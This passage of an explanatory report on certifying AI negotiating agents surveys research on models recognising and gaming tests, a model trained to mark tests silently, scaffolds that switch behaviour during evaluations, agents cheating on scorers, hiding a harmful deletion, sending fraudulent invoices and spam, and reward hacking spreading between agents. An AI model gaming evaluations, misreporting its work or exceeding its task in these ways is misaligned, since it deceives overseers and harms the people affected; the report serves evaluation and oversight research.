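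Project Deal provides evidence about how agents divide a surplus, but almost none about whether they keep their promises after making a deal. The participants handed over the goods in person, so no agent had the chance to ship poor-quality goods or delay a payment.

### Trials with several developers' models

Researchers have also tested models from more than one developer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, simulated 9,840 supply-chain negotiations with nine models from three providers. Two other 2026 trials come closer to everyday use, although agents did not trade goods with one another in either.

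In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that required sharing something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four such settings, and in all four the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and how often this happened varied considerably with both the model and the setting. A model's good record with shared budgets would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave in a group food order.

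The remedies depended on the setting too. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, the researchers stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did. Neither remedy requires the agents to have better dispositions, so a marketplace could impose similar rules on agents it knows little about.

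In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models a computer and $300 in real money, told them to make as much money as possible, and ran them for 72 hours. None earned anything. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs immediately voided. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Muse was once idle for more than 40 hours straight.

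All seven had the same instruction, so these differences in honesty and price fit Anthropic's finding that the model matters a great deal. But each model had only one 72-hour run, which can't show how much was due to chance. Qwen turned to invoices only after losing its email access, which might not have happened in another run.

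## Whether agents behave differently when tested

Apart from the office markets, nearly all the evidence so far comes from games and negotiations that testers made up, and a capable model may notice that they are made up. Whether this undermines the evidence depends on how the model responds, so this section distinguishes four things that often share a name.

Suppose the selling agent receives an inquiry about valve housings from a company that has no website. The agent may recognize the inquiry as a test, say so in its reasoning or in a message, bargain differently than it would with a real buyer, or exploit the scoring, for instance by reading the buyer's reservation price in a file that the tester forgot to delete. An agent can recognize a test and mention it but still bargain as usual, and it can read the forgotten file without suspecting a test. Evaluation awareness refers only to recognition,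 a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Evaluation gaming means that an agent or its developer produces a good test result that does not reflect the agent's conduct in use.

### How well models recognize tests

The most direct way to measure recognition is to show a model the record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions per record, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. *EvalDetectBench* reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6),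 and the newest model from each closed-model developer did best.

These numbers depend on the method used. Questions that work well for one model can perform near chance on another, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. They also found that 11.25% of the variance in the scores of real conversations was explained by which model had written them. All the models they asked rated conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. A tester who compares test conversations from one model with real conversations from another is therefore partly measuring writing style.

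An AUROC of 0.89 leaves many mistakes, and an agent that defected whenever it saw no sign of a test would soon get caught. But it could defect only when a negotiation looked unusually real. Suppose the scores of tests and of real negotiations follow bell curves of equal width, and the agent sets its threshold so that it defects in one test out of 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, like the strategic agent in the earlier model of testing, but it defects far more often in use:

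| Recognition (AUROC) | Defections in 10,000 real negotiations |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 10 |
| 0.76 | about 180 |
| 0.89 | about 880 |

The bell curves are an assumption, and real scores may be distributed differently at the extremes, where this agent would operate. The calculation also assumes that the agent considers the question during the negotiation. Li and colleagues measured what models can do when prompted, and explicitly did not measure how often models consider the question on their own.

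### Clues in the task and clues in the environment

To make a test less recognizable, a tester has to know which clues reveal it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute separated clues in the task from clues in the environment. The researchers started with records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarized the task in each record, and the researchers ran the same tasks again in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and produced the tools' output. Because the tasks were the same, only the environment could reveal the simulation.

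Three Claude models were mostly unable to tell a simulated session from a real one when shown the two together. The best picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance. The researchers then used the same environment for tasks that gave the agent an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. All three models rated these sessions as more test-like than real ones, so the task itself now gave the test away. However, all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself, so the effect of writing style that Li and colleagues measured could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

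Souly and colleagues note that clues in the task may be unavoidable when the task rarely occurs in real use. The clues are harmless if the same tasks are just as common in use, because the agent would then be equally suspicious there. They should therefore be less of a problem in tests of ordinary bargaining, since haggling over a price is a selling agent's normal work. Testing for lies is harder because the tester needs a tempting situation, such as a desperate buyer who cannot check any of the seller's claims, and the agent may suspect a trap.

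The agent's instructions may also matter. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), agents with different characters received a series of prompts, and the one instructed to be wary of exploitation commented most on being tested. Each character went through the prompts only once, in a single conversation, so this is little more than an anecdote. But a supplier could easily tell its selling agent to watch out for tricks, so it makes sense to measure test recognition for each configuration, as the paper suggests, and not once per model.

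### What models say about being tested

Researchers usually measure whether models say they suspect a test by having another language model search their reasoning and messages for such remarks. Across the scenarios of Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. The model that runs the test can return to an earlier point when the agent voices suspicion and try something else, so counting only the final attempt would give a lower rate than counting all of them.

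A low rate of spontaneous mentions can also mean that the model recognizes tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's results, in which spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. When the institute asked the models after the interaction, however, the rate at which they identified tests rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

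*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A tester of the selling agent could reasonably decline for the same reason. But if this were a general rule, a developer could get its agent certified by training it to stop mentioning tests.

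Researchers have tried to get around this by looking inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored new prompts by their position along it. At the best layer of each model, the score separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the score barely correlated with what the models said.

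This suggests that models represent more than appears in their output, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in style and subject, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of text rather than a belief about being tested. There were also so few remarks about testing that the score had little to correlate with.

### A model trained to recognize tests silently

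A detector of silent recognition is hard to validate because nobody knows whether the model took a given prompt for a test, and asking it changes the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues solved this by training a model to add a section sign to its answers whenever it believes it is in a test. They trained an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that do this. Then they trained it to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning, so the sign marks recognition that is mostly absent from its reasoning.

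The training largely worked. Without any special instructions, the model added the sign to 90.8% of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but to only 7.7% of its replies to real chats. On a benchmark of harmful requests, telling the model in its instructions that it was being evaluated raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. The trained model reasoned about the purpose of the test in 0.5% of cases on this benchmark, down from 14.0% for the original model.

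The researchers then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using the model's internal activity. They used ten probes like those of Heidari and colleagues, 22 readouts that translate internal activity into words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None of these methods consistently beat chance.

So a model can treat a prompt as a test and change its output as a result, and neither its stated reasoning nor current detectors reliably reveal this. The study doesn't show that models do this without special training. It also provides less evidence about agents than about exam questions. On two benchmarks of agentic tasks, the model added the sign in at most 6.3% of cases, even when its instructions explicitly stated that it was being evaluated.

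### Whether recognition changes conduct

To find out whether recognizing a test affects a model's behavior, researchers have to change the recognition and leave the rest of the test alone. They can insert or delete remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, or push its internal activity towards "test" or "real use". Donnelly and colleagues review several such experiments, which had differing results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that editing the reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that pushing the internal activity shifted safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the model. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

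Making tests more realistic also has mixed effects. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one model simulates users and tools, drafting four versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticizes every draft twice, and the conversation continues with the draft that looks most like real use. With this method, concerning behavior rose in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell in GPT-5.5.

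The method also changed the content of the tests, so the increase is not necessarily misconduct that the models had been hiding from testers. Requests for harm became subtler and more gradual, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with them more often. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior in the original tests had consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The more realistic tests no longer provoked these. Ahlqvist and colleagues believe that current models rarely game their tests.

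In bargaining, the direction of the effect is hard to predict. A selling agent that suspects a test might not invent a rival bid because it expects the tester to object. Or it might lie more freely because a fictional buyer cannot lose money, a possibility that Li and colleagues raise for tests in general. A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's score.

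No study seems to have measured how often agents recognize a test during a negotiation, or whether they then bargain differently. The closest is *Trilemma* (2026), in which five agents each acted for a different employee and one employee's private messages suggested that she wanted to avoid a task. In 350 cases with open models, 90 agents (26%) voiced a suspicion that they were in an evaluation. Another 38 treated their surroundings as simulated but didn't voice that suspicion. Suspicion also varied with the agent's role. Of the 26 suspicious agents that acted for an employee named Dan, 23 doubted that the people and their world were real, compared with 7 to 12 agents for each of the other employees. Buyers' and sellers' agents might also differ in what they notice, even if they use the same model.

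### Simulating deployment from real traffic

The strongest remedy so far replaces invented situations with recorded ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed it at OpenAI and tried it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and remove identifying information.
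2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast for real use.
5. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

The researchers examined whether GPT-5.2 recognized when it was being tested. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was a test, and monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading it.

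| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.8% | 0.018% |

In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, while traditional tests were off by factors between about 7 and almost 1,500. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this comparison. In practice, a new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original author persist even after another model has rewritten the last nine messages. A new selling agent might notice that the earlier messages attributed to it don't sound like its own.

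When the real rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

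Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on the state of the outside world. The researchers had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. Without further help, the simulated sessions were mistaken for the real ones in only 11.6% of paired comparisons. When the model was given the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the simulated and real sessions were indistinguishable.

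### Replaying a negotiation

A marketplace could use the same method on its recorded negotiations by cutting each one off after a buyer's message and letting the new selling agent reply. This should work quite well for claims about single messages. For example, if the agent invents a rival bid, the tester can detect the lie from the reply alone.

Replaying recorded negotiations works much less well for testing how an agent divides the surplus or returns cooperation, because these depend on the whole exchange. Suppose the old agent offered €47 and the buyer refused, but the new agent offers €44. The recorded refusal no longer fits, so the tester has to simulate the buyer's next message. If the new agent has a 70% chance each time of making an offer close enough to the old one, only 12% of the negotiations would still match the record after six offers. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful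 gain from simulating several turns of ordinary chat, but users in ordinary chat are not trying to get a better price, so this result may not apply to negotiations.

The additional information that made the simulated tools realistic would only partly help in simulating buyers. Past messages show how buyers write but not their reservation prices, so the simulator has to rely on guesses. A wrong guess would distort the measured split even if the agent found the buyer completely convincing.

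Simulated counterparts are also still fairly easy to spot. In the tests of Ahlqvist and colleagues, the models ranked a simulated conversation as more realistic than a real one in 1% to 14% of comparisons at first, and in 6% to 26% after the drafting and criticism. As the conversations became more realistic, they also strayed further from what the test was meant to examine. For example, a simulated buyer written to panic about a production stop might become calmer with every revision, since most real buyers are calm, and the tester would lose the situation they wanted to study.

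### Gaming by the developer

A product can also behave differently in tests because its maker designed it to. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars.

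The supplier could do something similar by adding a few lines to its agent's scaffold that look up the buyer's company and switch to gentler instructions if the company doesn't seem to exist. The language model would then need no evaluation awareness, and nothing in its reasoning would look suspicious. A tester who receives the scaffold could find those lines by reading it. Otherwise, the closest equivalent to the road test would be to order real housings through an established customer and compare the agent's conduct with its conduct in the test.

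Tuning an agent to a known benchmark is less blatant and doesn't require anyone to detect a test. The supplier could train its agent to split the surplus evenly in a published negotiation simulator, but the agent might still treat other buyers quite differently. Developers have also submitted special versions of their models for testing. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard for chat models, with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released publicly ranked much lower. Keeping the test items secret makes tuning harder, and the security startup Gray Swan does this for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. To prevent substitution, the tester also has to check that the tested version is the one in use.

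### Agents that exploit the scoring

The tracker, which went online in December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results:

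| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The main implication for a behavioral certificate is that a good score on an automated test can mean very different things depending on the model. If a bargaining test rewards closed deals and even splits, some agents will look for ways to produce those results without bargaining well. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a related problem it calls "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. An agent that used the forgotten file with the buyer's reservation price would be an example.

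The rates are averages over scenarios, so they don't show how the cheating was distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheated a fifth of the time, or from rare cheating in many scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%. A low rate is also harder to interpret than a high one, because an agent that recognized the scenarios as a check on cheating could have behaved well for that reason.

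Asking the agents does not settle whether they behave differently when tested. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five frontier models in a set of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards, they called this wrong less than half the time. The institute found the violations with an automated monitor and describes its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

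Testing agents one at a time can also underestimate how often they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Competing sellers see less of each other's work than teammates do, but a selling agent could learn which tricks had worked if the marketplace publishes completed deals.

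## What a behavioral certificate could truthfully say

A tester could already sign a useful certificate for the purchasing agent, though it would be much narrower than "this agent bargains in good faith". The sample below covers the supplier's selling agent. Its results are invented and assume tests on 3,000 separately written price negotiations and 300 simulated year-long trading relationships in which the buyer paid late once, then resumed paying on time.

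| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Selling agent, release 4.2, on a named and dated version of its language model; fingerprints of its instructions, tools and memory settings |
| Test period | 2–20 November 2026 |
| Counterparts | Ten kinds of simulated buyer, built on models from four developers; 300 price negotiations with each kind |
| Stakes and languages | Metal parts; orders of €10,000 to €600,000; English and German |
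| Invented rival bids | None in 3,000 negotiations. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% over the tested mix and at most 1% for any one kind of buyer |
| Seller's share of the surplus | 54% on average, ±2.5 points; ±10 points for each kind of buyer |
| Response to a late payment | Full quality again within a month of the next punctual payment in 288 of 300 relationships (95% interval: 93% to 98%) |
| Bridge assumptions | Real buyers resemble the ten kinds; the agent acts the same when it recognizes a test; the graders notice invented bids |
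| Access and funding | The tester read the scaffold but had no access to the model's weights; the supplier paid a fixed fee and redacted nothing |
| Suspension and expiry | Void after any change to the agent, or after 90 days; suspended after any confirmed invented bid |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. It identifies the tested files, but it doesn't prove that the supplier is still running them when the purchasing agent makes contact. For that assurance, the manufacturer needs a legal warranty or secure hardware that signs a record of the software it runs. If the supplier rents its language model from a developer, the supplier itself can only rely on the developer's word that the model hasn't changed.

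The tester should also supply evidence for each bridge assumption. It could compare the ten kinds of buyer with a marketplace's records, or plant lies in some transcripts and count how many the graders find. If the graders find only 80%, the overall bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

### One bound for ten kinds of buyer

By the rule of three, 3,000 negotiations without a failure put an upper bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate across the ten kinds of buyer. The bound for any one kind is 1%, because each kind took part in only 300 negotiations.

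Both numbers follow from the same calculation. If the agent fails with the ten kinds at rates p₁ to p₁₀, the probability that it passes every test is about e^(−300 × (p₁ + … + p₁₀)). This drops below 5% when the rates add up to more than 1%. The clean record is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.1% for every kind, or with a rate of 1% for one kind and zero for the other nine.

Suppose one of the ten kinds is a new customer with an urgent order, like the manufacturer. The bound for the manufacturer is then 1%, ten times the headline figure. If such customers make up 40% of a marketplace instead of the 10% in the tests, the bound for the whole marketplace rises to 0.4%. The tester would need 30,000 clean negotiations to bound every kind at 0.1%. If the existing 3,000 were further divided by two languages and three order sizes, each combination would have only 50 negotiations and a bound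 of about 6%.

The surplus share has a similar problem. Ten percentage points of a €10 surplus is €1 per housing, or €10,000 on the manufacturer's order, so the sample certificate gives only a rough idea of the price to expect.

### Claims the tester should refuse to sign

Liu shows that no number of clean tests can establish the claim "The agent never invents a rival bid", though the supplier's marketing department would probably prefer that stronger wording. The tester could sign that claim only with evidence of another kind, such as a proof that the scaffold blocks every mention of other bids.

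The claim "The agent bargains in good faith" has a different problem. The graders looked for only one kind of lie, so an agent that stalled every buyer until its stock ran low would have the same clean record. The tester can list the conduct it measured and let the reader decide whether that amounts to good faith.

The supplier also cannot promise, from these tests alone, that the selling agent will treat the manufacturer's agent as it treated the tester's simulated buyers. The manufacturer's agent may run on a model that was not in the tests and may behave differently. Some models change their behavior when they learn how similar the other agent is to them, and a seller's result can depend on which buyer it faces. The manufacturer could reduce this uncertainty by having its purchasing agent negotiate with the selling agent over invented orders before the first real one.

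### When the certificate lapses

The sample certificate is void after any edit to the agent, because small changes in wording can alter an agent's conduct. But a supplier that edits its agent's instructions every week would almost never have a valid certificate. The tester could instead permit some changes in advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a precedent in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the report METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models also applied to future models within a specified scope. For the selling agent, the scope might include new price lists but exclude new advice on how to negotiate. The certificate would then depend on another bridge assumption, that a new price list leaves the agent's conduct unchanged.

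The certificate could also be renewed with a short retest after each edit, but this gives a weaker result. With 300 new negotiations, the overall bound would be 1% and the bound for each kind of buyer would be almost 10%.

Dates help readers see which version a statement covers. METR (2026) separately reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage. It promised another review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents used inside four AI companies, likewise begins by giving the exact dates of its four-week assessment window.

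A certificate needs an expiry date even if nobody edits the agent. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and later rejected them. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after a firmware update, to make detection less likely. A tester can set the agent's clock forward to look for such a switch but cannot anticipate how the market will change, and new buyers' agents may appear within weeks.

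It is better to suspend the certificate after the first confirmed breach and find the cause than to rely on a purely statistical rule. An agent with the permitted failure rate of 0.1% would invent ten bids on average in 10,000 negotiations, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about 5% of the time. A statistical rule would therefore keep the certificate in force after fifteen proven lies, which few customers would accept. The cause matters because an isolated error may be compatible with the bound, whereas a lie the agent repeats in every negotiation of a certain type means that the mix of negotiations used in testing missed something.

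### METR's qualified attestations

METR's reviews of Anthropic are useful examples of how to word a certificate. They cover catastrophic risk rather than bargaining, but METR also has to draw conclusions about a model's behavior from incomplete evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its claims by likelihood. It says severe misalignment that is present in most situations and unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". In a supporting claim about the models' specific training, it says only "somewhat unlikely". Its listed limitations include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

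In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

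The reason for a conclusion determines when the conclusion stops holding. A conclusion based on a model's limited capabilities holds only until a more capable model replaces it. If the only reason the selling agent doesn't fix prices with rival suppliers is that it lacks the skill to arrange it, the tester should record that reason, and that part of the certificate should end at the next model upgrade.

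Jurkovic and colleagues also disclose the conditions of their work. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. Readers can use these disclosures to decide how much to discount the review, which they could not do if METR had published only a grade or a seal.

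In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) separated what it believed from what the submitted evidence established. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this and relied instead on evidence from after the model's release. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Similarly, a tester might believe that the selling agent is honest because thousands of customers have not complained, but the tester should keep that belief out of the field for test results.

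### Deeper access for evaluators

Later reviews gave evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) explains that a company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators examine the confidential material and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides which material falls into them.

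OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

The first results from inside Anthropic came out on November 5, and they show both the value and the limits of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR could therefore publish a disagreement on a sensitive point. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR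 was allowed to disclose this and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The work also took at least 27 weeks of one person's time to assess one question at one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees spent more than eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. No supplier of valve housings would pay for that, but a review of the underlying model could serve every company that builds agents on it. The supplier's tester would then only have to read the scaffold, which is much shorter and is the most likely place for a few lines that switch the agent's behavior during tests.

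Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses the social ties. Its published disagreement is some evidence of independence, but doesn't show that its authority is safe from revocation. Commercial testers would be less independent, because the supplier pays for its certificate and could choose a more lenient tester next time, whereas METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment.

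In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic objection that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would undermine human control. Bargaining is easier to measure because a tester can assign the reservation prices, but nobody has settled how much of the surplus is too much for an agent to take.

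### Secret tests, monitoring and escrow

Keeping the tests secret prevents the supplier from tuning its agent to them. But the secrecy is hard to maintain, because the supplier normally runs the agent on its own servers and sees every test message. The tester therefore has to keep writing new scenarios. Antivirus companies have the same problem with honeypots, decoy computers meant to attract viruses. Kovařík and colleagues describe an arms race in which viruses get better at detecting the decoys and the companies build better ones. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests are any good. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, warned in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing each set of scenarios once they stop using it.

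Monitoring observes the agent with real buyers instead of simulated ones, but it finds misconduct only after someone has suffered from it. Suppose the agent invents a rival bid in 0.5% of negotiations, and a marketplace audits 5% of all negotiations by asking the supplier to produce every bid its agent mentioned. The marketplace would detect the first invented bid after 4,000 negotiations on average, by which time the agent would have invented about 20. Withdrawing the certificate helps only if buyers check its status before each deal.

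A deposit that the supplier loses if caught lying can make the threat of an audit stronger. If an invented bid raises the price from €45 to €49, the supplier gains €40,000 on 10,000 housings. With a 5% chance of an audit, the deposit would have to exceed €800,000 to make the lie unprofitable. With a 25% chance, it would have to exceed only €160,000. More frequent audits cost more and expose more of the supplier's confidential dealings, while larger deposits exclude small suppliers.

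The supplier could also restrict what the agent is able to do. If the scaffold allows only a price, a quantity and an expiry date in each message, the agent has no way to invent a bid, and a tester can prove this from the program. But then the two agents can't discover that earlier delivery would suit both companies. In the earlier example, early delivery added €2 per housing to the surplus, so the restriction would cost the two companies €20,000 on this order. Adding a field for the delivery date would recover that amount, but somebody has to think of each useful field in advance.

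Contracts and escrow make the agent's disposition matter less. Suppose the supplier could save €3 per housing by using a cheaper alloy. The manufacturer puts €5 of the price per housing in escrow, and the supplier receives it only if an inspection finds no fault. If inspections detect the cheaper alloy 80% of the time, using it loses the supplier an average of €4 to save €3, so even a purely selfish agent would order the right alloy. Holding back €50,000 for a month at 6% annual interest costs €250, plus the inspection and occasional disputes, which is much cheaper than most testing. Enforceable contracts were also the most effective mechanism in CoopEval. But escrow works only for conduct that an inspector can verify afterwards, so it doesn't stop a seller from stalling or exaggerating its costs.

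### How publishing a disposition changes the game

Once buyers can read the certificate, they will bargain differently. Suppose a buyer makes one final offer for a housing that is worth €50 to it and costs the supplier €40. Some selling agents are soft and accept €42 or more, while tough ones refuse anything below €46. An offer of €46 always succeeds and gains the buyer €4, while an offer of €42 would gain it €8 but succeeds only with a soft agent. The buyer can expect to gain more by offering €46 unless it thinks at least half of the sellers are soft.

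| Selling agent | No certificate, buyer thinks most sellers are tough | No certificate, buyer thinks most sellers are soft | Disposition certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | €46 | €42 | €42 |
| Tough | €46 | no deal | €46 |

The soft agent never gains from the certificate and can lose €4 per housing, or €40,000 on the order. The tough agent never loses from being certified, and when buyers expect softness, its certificate turns a failed negotiation into a deal, which also benefits the buyer. But a soft agent can't protect itself by staying uncertified, because if only tough agents publish certificates, buyers will conclude that the others are soft and offer them €42.

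For the tough agent, the certificate works as a commitment. The supplier loses a €4 profit by refusing €44, so a buyer would normally expect it to give in. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from being visibly unable to concede, and a certified agent with a fixed minimum is in that position. The commitment is weaker the more easily the supplier can replace or override the agent. A certificate that lapses with every edit is a fairly weak commitment if the buyer can wait for the supplier to change the agent.

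Buyers can commit too. Suppose each side chooses either a flexible agent or a tough one, and a tough buyer never pays more than €44. Two flexible agents settle on €45, and each side gains €5. When a tough agent meets a flexible one, the tough side gains €6 and the flexible side €4, but two tough agents make no deal. If one agent in five on each side is tough, both choices earn €4.80 on average, so nobody has a reason to switch. Both sides are then worse off than if toughness could not be certified, because 4% of negotiations pair two tough agents and fail.

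Publishing that an agent reciprocates is much safer than publishing that it cooperates unconditionally. With the earlier payoffs and an 80% chance of another round, a buyer that knows the seller plays tit-for-tat still does best by always cooperating. If the buyer knew that the seller always cooperated, it would earn 3 per round by always defecting, and the seller would get nothing. The risk of disclosing forgiveness is between these two. If a certificate discloses that a supplier's agent forgives one late payment a year, the supplier should expect one late payment a year.

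Certified honesty also helps a seller that has a rival bid, because the buyer will now believe the seller's claim to have one. But if a certified agent changes the subject when asked about other bids, the buyer can guess that there are none. A seller that wants to avoid this could instruct its agent never to discuss other bids, whether or not there are any.

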